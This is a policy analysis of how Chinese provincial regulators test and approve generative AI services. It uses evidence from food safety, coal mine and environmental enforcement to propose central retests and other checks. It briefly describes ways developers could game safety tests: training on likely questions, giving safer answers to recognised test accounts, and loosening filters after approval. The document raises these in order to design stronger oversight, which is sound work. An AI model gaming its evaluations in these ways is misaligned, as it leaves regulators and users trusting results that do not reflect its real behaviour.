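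For AI filings, the central CAC would find it hard to put all the blame on a province, because it makes the final decision and publishes the list of approved services. But it could say that the province had tested the model and reported no problems. Other agencies could also share the blame. Sheng, Liu and Yao (2026), from a research institute of the police ministry, find that the police, the internet regulators and the industry ministry have unclear and overlapping duties over AI content. After a scandal, each could argue that another should have acted.

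### The Sanlu milk scandal

The best-known example of local officials hiding a safety failure is the milk scandal of 2008. Suppliers watered down their milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical, to disguise it. Melamine contains a lot of nitrogen, and the standard test estimated protein by measuring nitrogen, so the milk appeared rich in protein. According to Liu, at least six babies died and nearly 300,000 fell ill. The scandal centred on Sanlu, a large dairy firm in Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei province.

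Sanlu's products were exempt from inspection. A commentary in Zhengzhou Evening News (2008) explains that a product could earn a three-year exemption by passing at least three national or provincial checks in a row. Even without the exemption, ordinary inspections would probably have missed the melamine. Xinhua's *Inspection exemptions for food producers cancelled* (2008) reports that the national quality regulator still made yearly spot checks of exempt products, and that nobody had tested dairy products for melamine.

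AI tests could fail if developers train their models on likely questions, which can raise the score as melamine raised the protein reading. A province that tested developers with a good record less strictly would repeat the mistake behind the exemption, since a company can change its product after earning trust.

Blame matters most in what happened after Sanlu discovered the contamination. Zhao and Lim (2008), in *The Tainted Milk Formula Scandal*, set out the dates:

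- *December 2007:* Sanlu reportedly received its first complaints.
- *2 August 2008:* Sanlu informed the Shijiazhuang city government. Fonterra, a New Zealand company that owned 43% of Sanlu, learned of the problem the same day and pressed for a recall, which the local government blocked.
- *5 September:* Fonterra told the New Zealand government, which alerted Beijing.
- *8 September:* A newspaper in Gansu, a province far to the west, linked sick babies to an unnamed milk powder.
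- *9 September:* The city informed the province.
- *10 September:* The province informed the central government.

The city therefore kept the problem from the province for 38 days, and the province told Beijing a day after hearing of it. The South China Morning Post's *Food safety standards improved after crisis tarnished nation's image* gives 8 September as the date the province said it heard from the city, which would make the delay 37 days. Either way, the city reported the problem only when the news was already coming out.

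The law required the city to report promptly to the central government. In a public apology, the city blamed its lack of political sensitivity. It admitted it had worried about job losses and had hoped Sanlu could win back public trust by quickly improving its milk. Liu cites a commentator who thought the apology was really meant for the central leaders who would decide the officials' futures.

These reasons make Sanlu a mixed example. At first, the city hid the contamination mainly to protect a company it depended on, which is local protection. Fear of blame probably became more important as time passed, because each day of silence made reporting more dangerous for the officials. On 3 August, the city would have had to explain only the contaminated milk, but by the end of the month it would also have had to explain why it had said nothing for four weeks while babies kept drinking it.

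The central government may have added to the pressure. Beijing hosted the Olympic Games that August, and Zhao and Lim mention speculation that restrictions on reporting about food safety during the Games had delayed the warning. City officials could reasonably have expected that announcing a food scandal then would be unwelcome.

The mayor and the city's Party secretary lost their jobs. The official notice in Zhengzhou Evening News held the Party secretary directly responsible for reporting late and handling the case badly. The head of the national quality regulator resigned over the agency's failure to supervise the industry. These punishments should have taught local officials that they risked more by hiding a problem than by reporting it.

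In a new scandal over contaminated milk little more than a year later, state media reported claims that officials had waited almost a year before warning the public (Common Dreams, 2010).

Punishment may not be enough to make officials report problems. Suppose an official always loses 10 points for reporting a problem, but loses 40 points for hiding it only if it is discovered. Hiding it is the better choice for the official if the chance of discovery is below 25%. Raising the punishment from 40 points to 100 lowers this threshold to 10%, which helps only if officials think discovery is at least that likely. Reducing the loss for reporting from 10 points to 4 would also lower the threshold to 10%, with the punishment left at 40.

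### Deaths just below the limit

Officials can also hide part of a problem. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) studies a programme from 2004 that gave each Chinese province "death ceilings", yearly limits on various kinds of accidental deaths. Exceeding a limit could harm officials' chances of promotion.

The number of cases dropped sharply at the limit, much as reported growth rates cluster just above GDP targets. Officials probably left some deaths out of the count, since nobody can control accidents precisely enough to keep the yearly total just under the limit.

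The programme may still have saved lives. Accidental deaths fell more in provinces that also tied the promotion of city officials to safety. But these are reported deaths, so some of the additional decline could also be false.

A yearly limit on AI incidents in each province would probably have similar effects. An office close to its limit could classify a leak of private data as a minor technical fault, or wait until January to record it. Counting serious incidents might still be worthwhile if the central CAC collected complaints directly from users, because the provinces would then have less control over the numbers.

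### Who has been punished over AI

In the second phase of a 2026 national campaign against AI misuse, regulators removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and took action against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The CAC published examples of the accounts and apps it had penalised. Xinhua describes no penalties against officials.

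News reports on AI violations show local regulators as the ones imposing penalties. In December 2025, Chongqing's internet regulator announced penalties for the operator of an AI platform whose chat function had produced banned material. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) reports that the operator had not set up the required security and content moderation systems. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* describes similar action against four providers. Punishing a company quickly may protect users, and it also helps the local regulator avoid blame.

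There is no well-known case of a local regulator losing a job or a promotion because a filed AI service produced banned or harmful output. This weakens the argument that fear of blame makes provinces test strictly. If companies take nearly all the blame, a false pass does very little harm to the provincial office, as in the last row of the example, and the office has no strong reason to set a high pass mark.

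However, the lack of public cases doesn't prove that officials feel safe. The Party can discipline people without announcing it, and a poor evaluation or a missed promotion wouldn't make the news. It may also be that no filed service has yet caused a scandal big enough to end a career. Testers who remember Sanlu may expect severe punishment if one does.

The central government already has grounds for blaming local offices. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) reports that during the campaign local offices fulfilled their "territorial supervisory responsibility" (屬地監管責任), meaning each office's duty to supervise its own area. According to Xinhua, Beijing's regulators had platforms upgrade their review systems to detect new variants of banned material, while Shanghai's pushed platforms to audit themselves and published explanations of AI risks. Better detection should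 reduce harmful content directly. Self-audits and public information can help too, but they also produce evidence of effort even when they change little.

A provincial CAC would probably find it harder to hide a failure than Shijiazhuang did. A chatbot's users live all over China, and the province that approved it has no power over newspapers elsewhere. In the milk powder case, a newspaper in Gansu first linked the sick babies to the powder, which turned out to have come from Hebei. But users don't see every failure. If a developer privately told its provincial CAC that its chatbot had leaked personal data, the same office that had approved the chatbot would have to decide whether to tell Beijing.

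## Moving approval between levels and inspecting local work

When local officials test AI models badly or hide problems, the central government can respond in three ways. It can make the decisions itself. It can leave the decisions to local officials but take control of their pay and careers, so that they depend less on local leaders. Or it can let them carry on as before and check some of their work afterwards.

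Beijing makes the final decision on AI model filings, but not on registrations. Provinces still pay the testers, and the procedure in the Guangzhou guide ends when a company gets its filing number, with no later check. In regulating polluters or coal mines, China has tried moving approval to Beijing, changing who pays the testers, and adding later checks. It has sometimes reversed these changes, so researchers can compare the results.

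### Who approves an incinerator

The closest precedent for AI approval is the *environmental impact assessment*. A company that wants to build a chemical plant or an incinerator submits a report on the likely damage, and in principle it cannot start building until an environmental authority approves the report.

Article 23 of China's Environmental Impact Assessment Law divides decisions on projects between levels of government. The national environment ministry decides on nuclear facilities, top-secret projects, projects that cross a provincial border, and those that need approval from the State Council or a body acting for it. Each province decides which offices handle the rest.

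A project therefore normally gets one review, whereas an AI model goes through a provincial test and then a central review. Registration is more like environmental approval because local offices decide alone on the cases that Beijing considers less risky.

Under the law, if a project may harm a neighbouring area and the environmental authorities on the two sides disagree about the report, the authority above them both decides. A similar rule for AI would send almost every disputed chatbot to Beijing, since chatbots have users in every province.

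In 2013 the environment ministry prepared to hand more approvals down to local governments, to make the process "simpler, faster and more efficient". Li Bo, director of the environmental group Friends of Nature, objected in Dialogue Earth's *Devolving EIAs to local officials is a mistake, warn Chinese NGOs*. Li's main example was a waste incinerator that a Beijing district decided to build in 2011 on the site of a nature park. The ministry would once have examined such a large and unpopular project, but it had already handed approval of incinerators down to the provinces, so the city's environmental bureau approved it. According to Li, the supporting report contained fabrications. The institute that wrote it had also produced a report for an incinerator in another city, which listed dead people among the members of the public who took part.

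The ministry said it would use the time it saved to assess whole regional plans. Li agreed that this could be more valuable in theory but doubted it would work. In the four years since the rules on regional assessments appeared, local authorities had altered 22% of national nature reserves to make room for development. Li wanted the ministry to wait until local governments stopped judging development by GDP, other ministries supported the regional assessments, and the public had a real say in major projects.

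One bad incinerator doesn't show that provinces generally approve worse projects than the ministry would. A fabricated report might have fooled the ministry too.

### When lower levels gain power

Statistical studies mostly support Li's worry, at least for China. Between 2000 and 2010, some counties gained management powers that had belonged to the cities above them. *事权下放与基层环境治理* (2024) uses difference-in-differences to compare these counties with others, and finds that their industrial waste gas increased by about 2.6 billion cubic metres, or 34% of the average for all counties in the sample. The counties produced more pollution and did less to clean it up. But they gained many economic powers at the same time, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of weaker environmental approval.

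A more direct test comes from India, which in 2006 let state authorities decide on the environmental clearance of certain activities that had needed national approval. Lovo's *The effect of environmental decentralization on polluting industries in India* used data on firms from 1998 to 2012 and found that the number of new polluting firms then rose in states with weak enforcement. The accepted version of the paper also links strong state enforcement to a fall of close to 12% in that number. Lovo thinks average strictness may have increased, because the states with strong enforcement tend to be larger and richer.

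Handing approval down to India's states therefore widened the differences between them but didn't necessarily make the country less strict overall. The result would probably be worse if Chinese provinces could complete AI filings alone, because a strict Indian state keeps a dirty factory away from its residents, but a strict Chinese province couldn't protect its residents from a chatbot that another province had approved.

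Local authorities can also weaken approval by requiring it for fewer projects. In *China's EIA Rollback*, Best describes how Shanghai exempted road expansions, gas pipelines and some manufacturing from environmental assessment. A provincial CAC could do something similar by treating a heavily modified model as an application that only needs to be registered. But the central government isn't always stricter. Best also criticises a 2016 change to the national law that let projects get permits before anyone had assessed them.

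### Coal mines under provincial control

Beijing handed control of coal mining to the provinces and later took part of it back. Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, found that death rates were higher when the provinces were in charge, and that the increase was larger where the responsible official was a native of the province.

According to the 2011 draft of Jia and Nie's *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, Beijing handed the large state coal mines to the provinces in March 1998 to make the mines profitable. The provinces received the mines' taxes and became responsible for supervising their safety. In February 2001, a new national agency took over safety supervision, but the provinces kept control of the mines' management.

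Jia and Nie explain the deaths with a model of collusion. A mine can produce coal safely or, with the local government's permission, use a cheaper method that sometimes causes accidents. The local government gains more from giving permission when it keeps more of the mine's revenue. Secret deals also require trust, so they should be easier for an official with local roots. Newspapers make these deals riskier by increasing the chance that someone will expose an accident.

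The draft covers 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005. Provincial control raised the death rate by about half of its average of 2.5 deaths per million tonnes of coal. This estimate is open to doubt because every province changed at the same time, so something else that happened between 1998 and 2000 could have made mines more dangerous.

The comparison between officials is more convincing. In each province, one vice-governor was responsible for industrial safety, and about 43% of these vice-governors were natives of their province. While the provinces supervised safety, death rates were about twice as high under natives as under outsiders. The gap was not clear before 1998 and disappeared after 2001. Natives might also have found it easier to hide deaths, in which case the true gap was even larger.

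The gap disappeared even though the provinces still managed the mines, so control over safety supervision may have mattered more than control over the business. If the same is true of AI, a province could keep investing in its developers without much harm to safety, as long as someone else tested the models.

### Reports that always end in approval

Moving a decision to Beijing helps less if the evidence is still poor. In Sixth Tone's *Why China’s Environmental Impact Assessors Are Giving Up*, a former assessor says everyone knew from the start that a project would win approval. The construction company usually hired the assessor and paid in instalments, the last due only after the authorities approved the report. By then the company had often bought land and hired staff. The assessor's job was to avoid major errors and "optimise" smaller problems away.

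Competition among assessment agencies made matters worse. After the government stopped licensing them to break their close ties with regulators, prices fell and many new agencies opened, some of which filled in templates instead of studying the site. One agency with a single registered assessor produced 64 full reports and 1,576 shorter forms in four months, for projects in 25 provinces. In a later nationwide check, the ministry blacklisted 265 companies and 217 assessors.

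This is one person's account, but *信息中介的竞争与监管研究*, by He and Quan, finds the same pattern in national data. The number of agencies rose from about 1,000 to more than 9,000 within a few years of the 2019 change, and poor reports became much more common. A city's sulphur dioxide rose by about 4.5% for each one-standard-deviation increase in the number of agencies. A developer choosing among outside AI testers would have the same reason to prefer a fast and friendly one.

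A central reviewer who only reads an AI developer's own safety report has much the same problem as an official reading an environmental assessment.

### Local inspectors with a new employer

Local governments used to control the staff and budgets of their environmental agencies. In 2002, Shaanxi province tried moving this control to a higher level of government. According to Dialogue Earth's *The logic behind China's centralisation of environmental oversight*, enforcement in the counties improved, but the counties resented losing the budgets.

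In 2016 China began a much larger reform of the same kind, called *vertical management*. County environmental agencies became branches of the city's environmental bureau. The city took over their funding, management and promotions, so county leaders lost direct control of them. The staff still worked in the same counties but answered to the city rather than to Beijing.

*Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources*, a 2024 study by Zhu, Qiu and Liu in *The China Quarterly*, measures the reform's effect in 271 cities between 2015 and 2018. Provinces started the reform at different times, so the researchers could use difference-in-differences. Eleven cities in Hebei came under the reform in 2017 and another 98 cities in 2018. The rest, which had not started yet, were the comparison group.

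Sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about 9,000 tonnes per city, or 35% of their 2016 level. Industrial dust also fell, but the drop was not quite statistically significant in one of the two main models. An index combining the two pollutants fell by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The reform could have worked by giving inspectors more money and staff, which Zhu and colleagues reasoned would lead to more investigations, or by shielding them from county leaders, which would make each investigation more effective. The number of investigations did not rise. Before the reform, an additional penalty case over air pollution had no measurable effect on emissions, but afterwards it was associated with a reduction of about 700 tonnes of sulphur dioxide. They conclude that the reform worked mainly by reducing local protection of polluters.

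The reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't rule out that resources had an effect. Better-equipped inspectors might build stronger cases without bringing more of them. The data also leave out investigations that ended without a penalty, so inspectors may have made more visits than the data show. Zhang, Chen and Liu (2025), in *环保垂直管理改革对生态环境治理能力的影响*, studied 238 cities from 2011 to 2019 and found that the reform worked both by reducing interference and by increasing environmental spending. They measured the cities' capacity for environmental governance rather than emissions alone.

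A fall of 35% is also surprisingly large for a change of employer. The estimate relies on official pollution figures, and most of the reformed cities had only one year of data after the change. Adding data from 2019 gave similar results, as did allowing for central inspections. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. Consistent with this, *环保垂直管理制度改革与企业进入异质性* (He and Yu, 2025) found that the reform discouraged new polluting firms and attracted cleaner ones.

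Interviews in five provinces showed that county branches could no longer issue decisions in their own name. Some officials in Hebei therefore spent at least a day each week travelling to the city for a stamp, and sometimes the person who held it was out. Many staff did not meet the city's hiring standards and stayed on the county payroll, although the county no longer had much reason to support them. Inspectors also lost the chance of promotion to other county departments. An official in Zhejiang complained that the agency used to sit in the front row at county meetings and now sat in the third, beside local branches of state companies. Inspectors still needed help from other county agencies but had less influence over them.

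### Inspection tours from Beijing

Central inspectors can check local work without taking over the decisions or the staff. The environment ministry began setting up regional centres for this in 2006, but Xu, Wang and Luan (2025), in *Selective decentralization under the trend of centralization*, explain that the centres could investigate violations but not punish anyone. In January 2012, a cadmium spill in the Longjiang River in Guangxi, southern China, became a national scandal four days after one centre finished a routine inspection of heavy metal controls in the region.

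The central government then took a much more forceful approach, sending inspection teams to all 31 provinces between December 2015 and late 2017, usually for about a month each. The teams, which included officials from the ministry and the Party's central office, inspected factories without warning and opened hotlines for complaints. Karplus and Wu (2020) report in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* that the tours led to penalties for more than 29,000 companies and consequences for almost 18,000 officials. Fines totaled 1.4 billion yuan, roughly 48,000 yuan per company.

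Karplus and Wu studied 973 coal power plants in 89 cities, using hourly readings from the nearest air monitors. The timing of an inspection had little to do with how polluted a place was, and provinces learned of it at most six weeks ahead. Sulphur dioxide near the plants fell by about a quarter while inspectors were present, then returned to its earlier level within two to three months of their departure.

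The quick return makes sense for this pollutant because running a scrubber costs a plant about a quarter of its profit margin, by one estimate, and the plant saves that money as soon as it switches the scrubber off. The central government could see the readings from the automatic monitors, so it could have known that pollution was rising again. Better information apparently did not keep pollution down once the threat of punishment had passed.

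Pollution returned fastest at plants that answered to the central government. A city's environmental bureau finds it hard to discipline a company that outranks the city. Provincial CACs may have the same difficulty with AI models from centrally owned companies. If so, central supervision would be most useful for the companies that already have the strongest ties to Beijing.

### Whether the effects last

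Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement lasted. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found that the inspections had longer-term effects on city air, mainly on sulphur dioxide and small particles. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* reports limited effects even in the short term, with no significant change in sulphur dioxide.

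Karplus and Wu's readings came from monitors close to power plants, so they are probably the best evidence of how those plants behaved. Other polluters may have reacted differently. For example, a small workshop that closes during an inspection may never reopen, while a power plant will keep running.

Repeating the tours did not solve the problem. Wu, in *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections*, found that the second national round had weaker effects because plants had learned how serious the campaign was. Complaints from the public had no lasting effect either. People tended to report pollution they noticed around them, such as smoke from barbecue stalls, rather than the worst power plants. But direct attention to plants that outranked the city may have made the second round's effect on them last longer.

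Continuous supervision looks more promising. Zhang, Chen and Guo (2018), in *Does central supervision enhance local environmental enforcement?*, used a regression discontinuity design to study a Chinese programme in which the central government specially monitored certain firms. They found that it cut the firms' organic water pollution by at least 26.8%. That is about as large as the temporary effect of the inspection tours, although the two studies cover different pollutants.

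Central authority may also prolong the effects of a short enforcement campaign. *Recentralization and the long-lasting effect of campaign-style enforcement* examines cases from 2014 to 2016 in which higher authorities summoned local leaders to discuss their environmental failures. The effects of these meetings lasted longer when the central government had real power over the matter as well as formal authority. They were also stronger for officials who had been in their posts longer, perhaps because those officials knew how to get things done locally.

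Supervision achieves little if the penalties are trivial. Probe International's *China Energy Industry* (2026) describes the disaster at the Liushenyu coal mine, the deadliest in China for nearly 17 years. The authorities had fined the mine six times between 2017 and 2025, a total of just over 510,000 yuan, while the company had assets of about 10 billion yuan. The mine also routinely deceived inspectors. The rules on AI companions cap fines at 200,000 yuan, which would also mean little to a large developer. An order to stop the service would worry the developer far more.

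### Stopping every project in a city

The environmental authorities can also punish local governments directly by suspending the approval of new projects in a whole area until it fixes its pollution. Dialogue Earth's *EIA regulation becomes key weapon in local fights to curb pollution* reports 120 such suspensions between 2006 and July 2015, of which the ministry or its predecessor imposed 48, provinces 67 and cities five. The first followed a diesel leak that shut the waterworks in Luzhou, a city in Sichuan. For 62 days, the province approved no new projects there except ones that would reduce pollution.

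A suspension hurts local leaders because they depend on investment. One environmental official said, "Local governments get nervous when they can’t get investment." By June 2015, a suspension in the city of Anyang had lasted 223 days and held up 118 projects worth almost 10 billion yuan.

The drawback is that a clean factory has to wait because of what its neighbours did. Legal experts also complained about the lack of clear national rules on when a suspension should apply, how far it should extend and what procedure to follow. The environmental law that took effect in 2015 gave the power to suspend to provinces and the ministry, but some city and county offices were using it too.

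The government has closed existing factories in a similarly crude way. Van der Kamp's *Clean Air at What Cost?* found that between 2010 and 2015 the authorities forced thousands of factories in 11 polluting industries to stop or cut production, in 269 of China's 287 prefecture-level cities. The closures were often sudden and did not depend on whether a factory had broken the rules. They improved air quality but did great harm to growth and jobs.

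Van der Kamp calls this *blunt force regulation*. In *Clean Air at What Cost?* (Made in China Journal, 2023), she says leaders use it to force local officials to act, especially after long failures to control pollution. Ordinary enforcement takes many steps, such as measuring emissions, issuing a fine and returning to check for changes, and local officials can quietly neglect any of them. Closing a factory takes one step, and a superior can easily see whether it has happened.

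Part of the evidence for this explanation comes from a case in southern China, where neither the level of pollution nor a wish to reduce surplus production could explain the indiscriminate closures (van der Kamp 2023, *Blunt Force Regulation and Bureaucratic Control*). An article with the same title adds that places where officials complied less with orders from above had more forced closures. This is a correlation, and unusually stubborn pollution could contribute to both the low compliance and the closures. But if Beijing doesn't trust local officials to tell it which factories are bad, that would explain why a government with such a large bureaucracy uses a method as wasteful as closing good factories along with bad ones.

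### Options for AI tests

The central CAC could adapt any of these remedies, which differ greatly in how much they would delay companies and how much local knowledge they would lose.

| Option | Delay for developers | Loss of local knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Central staff test every model | Long if there are too few testers | Large |
| Beijing pays provincial testers | Small, unless Beijing must sign every decision | Moderate, growing over time |
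| Beijing retests a random sample of approved models | None before launch | None |
| Beijing suspends a province's right to forward models | Potentially months, for every developer there | None directly |

*Central testers* would end provincial influence over the result, and fewer would be needed than one might expect. Suppose a thorough test takes 20 hours and a tester has 300 working hours in two months. Nine people could have tested all 133 models that completed a filing in September and October 2026, and 24 could have tested both those models and the 224 registered applications. If twice as many products were submitted as passed, the work would take 48 testers. These hours are invented, but a national agency could afford even several times as many testers.

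Finding qualified testers would be harder than paying for them. Central staff would also know less about local slang, minority languages and the companies themselves. Local knowledge matters less for questioning a chatbot than for inspecting a food factory, but it matters more when testers need to visit a company to see how it handles its data. If Beijing tested every model, a single weak office could let through unsafe models from across the country. The national drug regulator's failures in the 2000s show that a central office isn't necessarily careful.

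*Central pay for provincial testers* would keep people who know the local companies. The environmental reform is some evidence for this approach, but it moved staff up only one level, from county to city. Coal mine supervision after 2001 is a closer precedent. The central CAC could avoid a queue for approval by letting provincial staff sign their own decisions, within published rules. It would also have to offer them a career, for example through posts in other provinces or at the centre, since they would lose the usual moves into other parts of the provincial government.

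A cheaper version would leave pay unchanged and appoint the heads of provincial CACs from outside the province. The coal mine results make this attractive, although a newcomer might take a year or two to learn which companies need closer scrutiny.

*Random retests* would not delay launches or change the provincial test. They would be most useful for registrations, which no central reviewer sees. If 20% of a province's registered applications are unsafe and a retest always detects an unsafe one, retesting ten at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one unsafe application. If only 5% are unsafe, the chance is 40% with ten retests and 79% with 30.

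Judging by the power plants, Beijing should spread the retests over the year instead of running a one-month campaign. A developer can loosen a filter overnight, much as a plant can switch off a scrubber. Improvements from training are harder to reverse by accident, but a later version can still lose them. Testers should therefore write new questions each time and test both the version the public uses and the model without its filter.

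The consequences of a failed retest matter as much as the test itself. If one failure could end an official's career, provinces would hold back every doubtful model. Beijing could instead act only when a province's failure rate was well above that of provinces with similar developers. It could also retest a few models that provinces had held back, to identify offices that refuse too many models to protect themselves.

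*Suspending a province's right to forward models* is the AI equivalent of freezing environmental approvals. Local leaders would notice it immediately, but it would also affect every careful developer in the province. Beijing's developers hold roughly 27% of all filings, so at the pace of September and October 2026, a freeze there as long as Luzhou's could have delayed about 36 models. Smaller companies might run out of money while they waited.

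The central CAC could limit the damage by testing the province's models itself during a suspension. It could also let companies keep releasing updates that fix safety problems, as Sichuan allowed projects that reduced pollution. Clear rules on what triggers and ends a suspension would make the threat more credible and harder for officials to use against a province for other reasons. If random retests had already identified the types of model that a province tested badly, Beijing could suspend its right to forward those types and let it keep forwarding the rest.

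## How far this evidence applies to AI testing

Factories, drug advertisements and coal mines have supplied most of the evidence on how Chinese officials test and inspect. Applying it to AI takes an argument from comparison:

1. Local officials often enforced the rules weakly or selectively in those older fields.
2. They did so because local leaders gained from the companies, had power over the regulators, and expected Beijing to miss much of what happened.
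3. Provincial CACs work under the same three conditions.
4. Nothing about AI changes how officials respond to those conditions.

If all four premises are true, provinces probably test AI models weakly or selectively too.

The first premise is sound as long as "often" isn't read as "usually", because researchers tend to study fields with visible failures and are less drawn to offices where inspectors quietly did their job.

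Some evidence supports each condition in the second premise. The gap between factories on either side of a river monitor was large only where the city's Party secretary was young enough to hope for promotion, so what leaders stand to gain seems to matter. Sulphur dioxide emissions fell after county leaders lost control of inspectors' pay. Reported air pollution jumped when automatic monitors made the readings harder to alter.

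The third premise is only partly true. The province has power over the testers, but its leaders gain little from any one chatbot, and outsiders don't know how much the central review misses.

At least some reviewers seem to try out the products. Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a 2026 guide from a company that sells help with the procedure, says that applications are often delayed because the documents don't match the actual product, which a regulator could hardly notice from the documents alone. The guide doesn't say whether provincial or central staff usually find the mismatch.

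The fourth premise is the weakest, because AI differs from the older fields in several ways that should affect rigor.

### What is different about AI

A steelworks mostly pollutes its own region, where residents can complain to the leaders who allowed it. But most of a chatbot's users live in other provinces, so its home province bears less of the harm from lenient testing and has less reason to test strictly. River pollution is a better comparison than city smog, because rivers also carry waste to people in other provinces.

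Beijing can retest a chatbot without sending anyone to the developer, which should make provinces test more strictly, but only if a bad result has consequences. Power plants polluted again once inspectors left, even though Beijing could see the readings.

Remote testing also has limits. A developer that recognises an official test account could give it safer answers, so testers would need ordinary accounts. They would also need the right phones to test services that run on the phone itself. According to the central CAC, three of the 133 services that completed a filing in September and October 2026 run this way.

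Updating a model reduces the value of its first test. A factory may keep the same furnace for 20 years, while a developer can replace its model several times a year. In *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of more than 6,000 registry entries, Qian explains that the registry lists families of models instead of versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, although R1 introduced a new way of reasoning through problems.

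The central CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October 2026, when more than 1,100 services already had filings. Developers must have updated far more models than that. This suggests that official retesting after updates is rare, unless it happens outside the filing system. It doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules, because some updates are too small to need a new assessment and a company can assess an update without changing its filing.

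Updates also give testers an excuse if a chatbot causes a scandal eight months after approval, because the province can say that it tested a different version. That excuse weakens the fear of blame that might otherwise make the first test stricter.

However, fixing a chatbot's bad answers often costs much less than treating a factory's waste. A developer may only need a better filter or some additional training. Qian cites a figure of about $535,000 for the computing power that the Shanghai developer MiniMax rented to train its M1 model, and a round of safety training would normally cost much less. Local leaders therefore have less reason to ask for a lenient test. A long delay can still hurt a developer when competitors release new models every few months.

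The biggest difference is in political priority. Growth usually ranked above pollution control, at least until the government set binding pollution targets, whereas political control of speech has ranked very high for as long as China has regulated chatbots. A provincial leader who would tolerate river pollution for the sake of growth would be foolish to tolerate a chatbot that mocks the national leadership. This makes testing stricter, but only on political questions.

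The older evidence is therefore a poor guide to how provinces test political content. It is more useful for risks that Beijing seldom notices, where a province can be lenient with few consequences for itself. Even with those risks, Beijing has a better chance of correcting the problem than it had with factories, because models are cheap to fix and easy to retest.

### Whether a developer can choose an easier province

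Just as polluting industries grew upstream of stricter cities, AI developers might look for a province with easier tests.

The rules leave companies some room to choose which province reviews them. Under the Guangzhou guide, a company is to apply to its local provincial CAC, which Sabio interprets as the CAC of the province where the company is registered. A Hangzhou developer therefore can't apply directly in Sichuan, but it might be able to set up a subsidiary there and apply through that.

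Large groups already have companies in several provinces. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, a 2025 analysis of the registry, lists algorithm filings by Alibaba's workplace app DingTalk and its food delivery business Ele.me. DingTalk's filing number begins with the code for Zhejiang and Ele.me's with the code for Shanghai. Both companies have ordinary business reasons for their locations, but a group like Alibaba could choose which subsidiary offers a new chatbot.

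Provinces also differ enough to make choosing between them worthwhile. Mok (2024) reports in *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* that Shanghai's regulator issued its own notice on filings in April 2024. Sabio writes in *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* that registration has no uniform national checklist and that some offices want to test a product before they accept the full application. These procedural differences don't prove that some provinces test more strictly than others, but they make it easier for strictness to vary.

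An empty office in another province might not be enough, because the applicant has to answer the regulator's questions, keep test accounts working and correct problems. It may also need other internet licences. Moving the engineers would be expensive, and a company that left its home city could lose the support of investors and officials.

Local rewards, which Qian puts at up to 5 million yuan per filing, can outweigh these costs for a small company. For a large company, launching sooner matters more than the reward. Suppose moving would bring a company either a reward of 1 million yuan or a launch two months earlier. A start-up whose app would earn 100,000 yuan a month would gain 200,000 yuan from the earlier launch, so it should choose the reward. A company whose app would earn 10 million yuan a month would gain 20 million, so it should choose the earlier launch. Neither company would be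 moving to get a more lenient test, so a company's move is weak evidence that its new province tests badly.

Qian thinks the rewards are large enough to influence where companies operate, but names no company that moved to get them. He says some registry entries are "perhaps" only a response to the rewards. Gradient Flow's *Inside China’s AI Registry* says provincial computing subsidies are shifting where companies fine-tune and run models. It gives no examples either, and computing subsidies would attract companies regardless of how strict the tests were.

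Approvals are also concentrated in places that developers would choose anyway. In April 2025, Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu held nearly 80% of the 3,739 entries that Trivium China counted, but only 505 of all the entries were model filings. The rest were older algorithm filings, which don't involve a provincial test. Qian, whose data run to November 2025, found that the same five places accounted for more than 80% of the models that companies had developed or deployed.

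Local announcements from late 2026 show where some AI services are now being approved. 千龙网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reports six new filings in Beijing, and 第一财经's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reports 106 new registrations there. In Guangdong, 第一财经's *广东省新增3款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reports three new filings, and 每日经济新闻's *广东省新增7款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reports seven new registrations.

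| Place | Filings, total | Registrations, total |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 325 (28 October) | 352 (19 November) |
| Guangdong | 230 (11 November) | 108 (20 October) |
| All of China | 1,245 (31 October) | 955 (31 October) |

Shanghai had 211 registrations in early August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services taking total to 211* (2026).

Beijing and Guangdong together hold about 45% of all filings. Beijing announced in February that it had halved its average filing time, yet its share of filings was 27% at the start of the year and about 26% in October. If many developers were moving to wherever approval was fastest, Beijing's share should have grown. But other provinces may have become faster too, and companies could still be moving in small numbers or between other provinces.

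Choosing a province would help a developer most with a registration, which has no central review.

Some state-owned companies may not deal with a province when they file their models. Trivium China lists models from the oil company PetroChina, a research institute of the electricity company State Grid, and a company under the civil aviation regulator. Their filing numbers begin with *ZhongYangQiYe* ("central state-owned enterprise") instead of the name of a province. This suggests a separate route, possibly without a provincial test, but the numbers don't show who examined the models.

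### Filings compared with registrations

The published figures can't show whether local offices are too lenient on their own. The two procedures look like a natural experiment on the value of central review, in which more bad answers from registered applications than from filed services might suggest local leniency, but the figures don't support a conclusion either way.

Registrations have grown faster than filings. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) counts 48 filings and 46 registrations in January and February. By September and October, filings had nearly tripled and registrations had increased almost fivefold.

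Local offices could have become more lenient, but they could also have received five times as many applications. January and February included the Chinese New Year holiday. Sabio reports that the 2026 campaign against AI misuse targeted companies that had skipped a required filing or registration, which would have given those companies a good reason to apply. Without the number of refusals, nobody outside the government can tell how much each explanation contributed.

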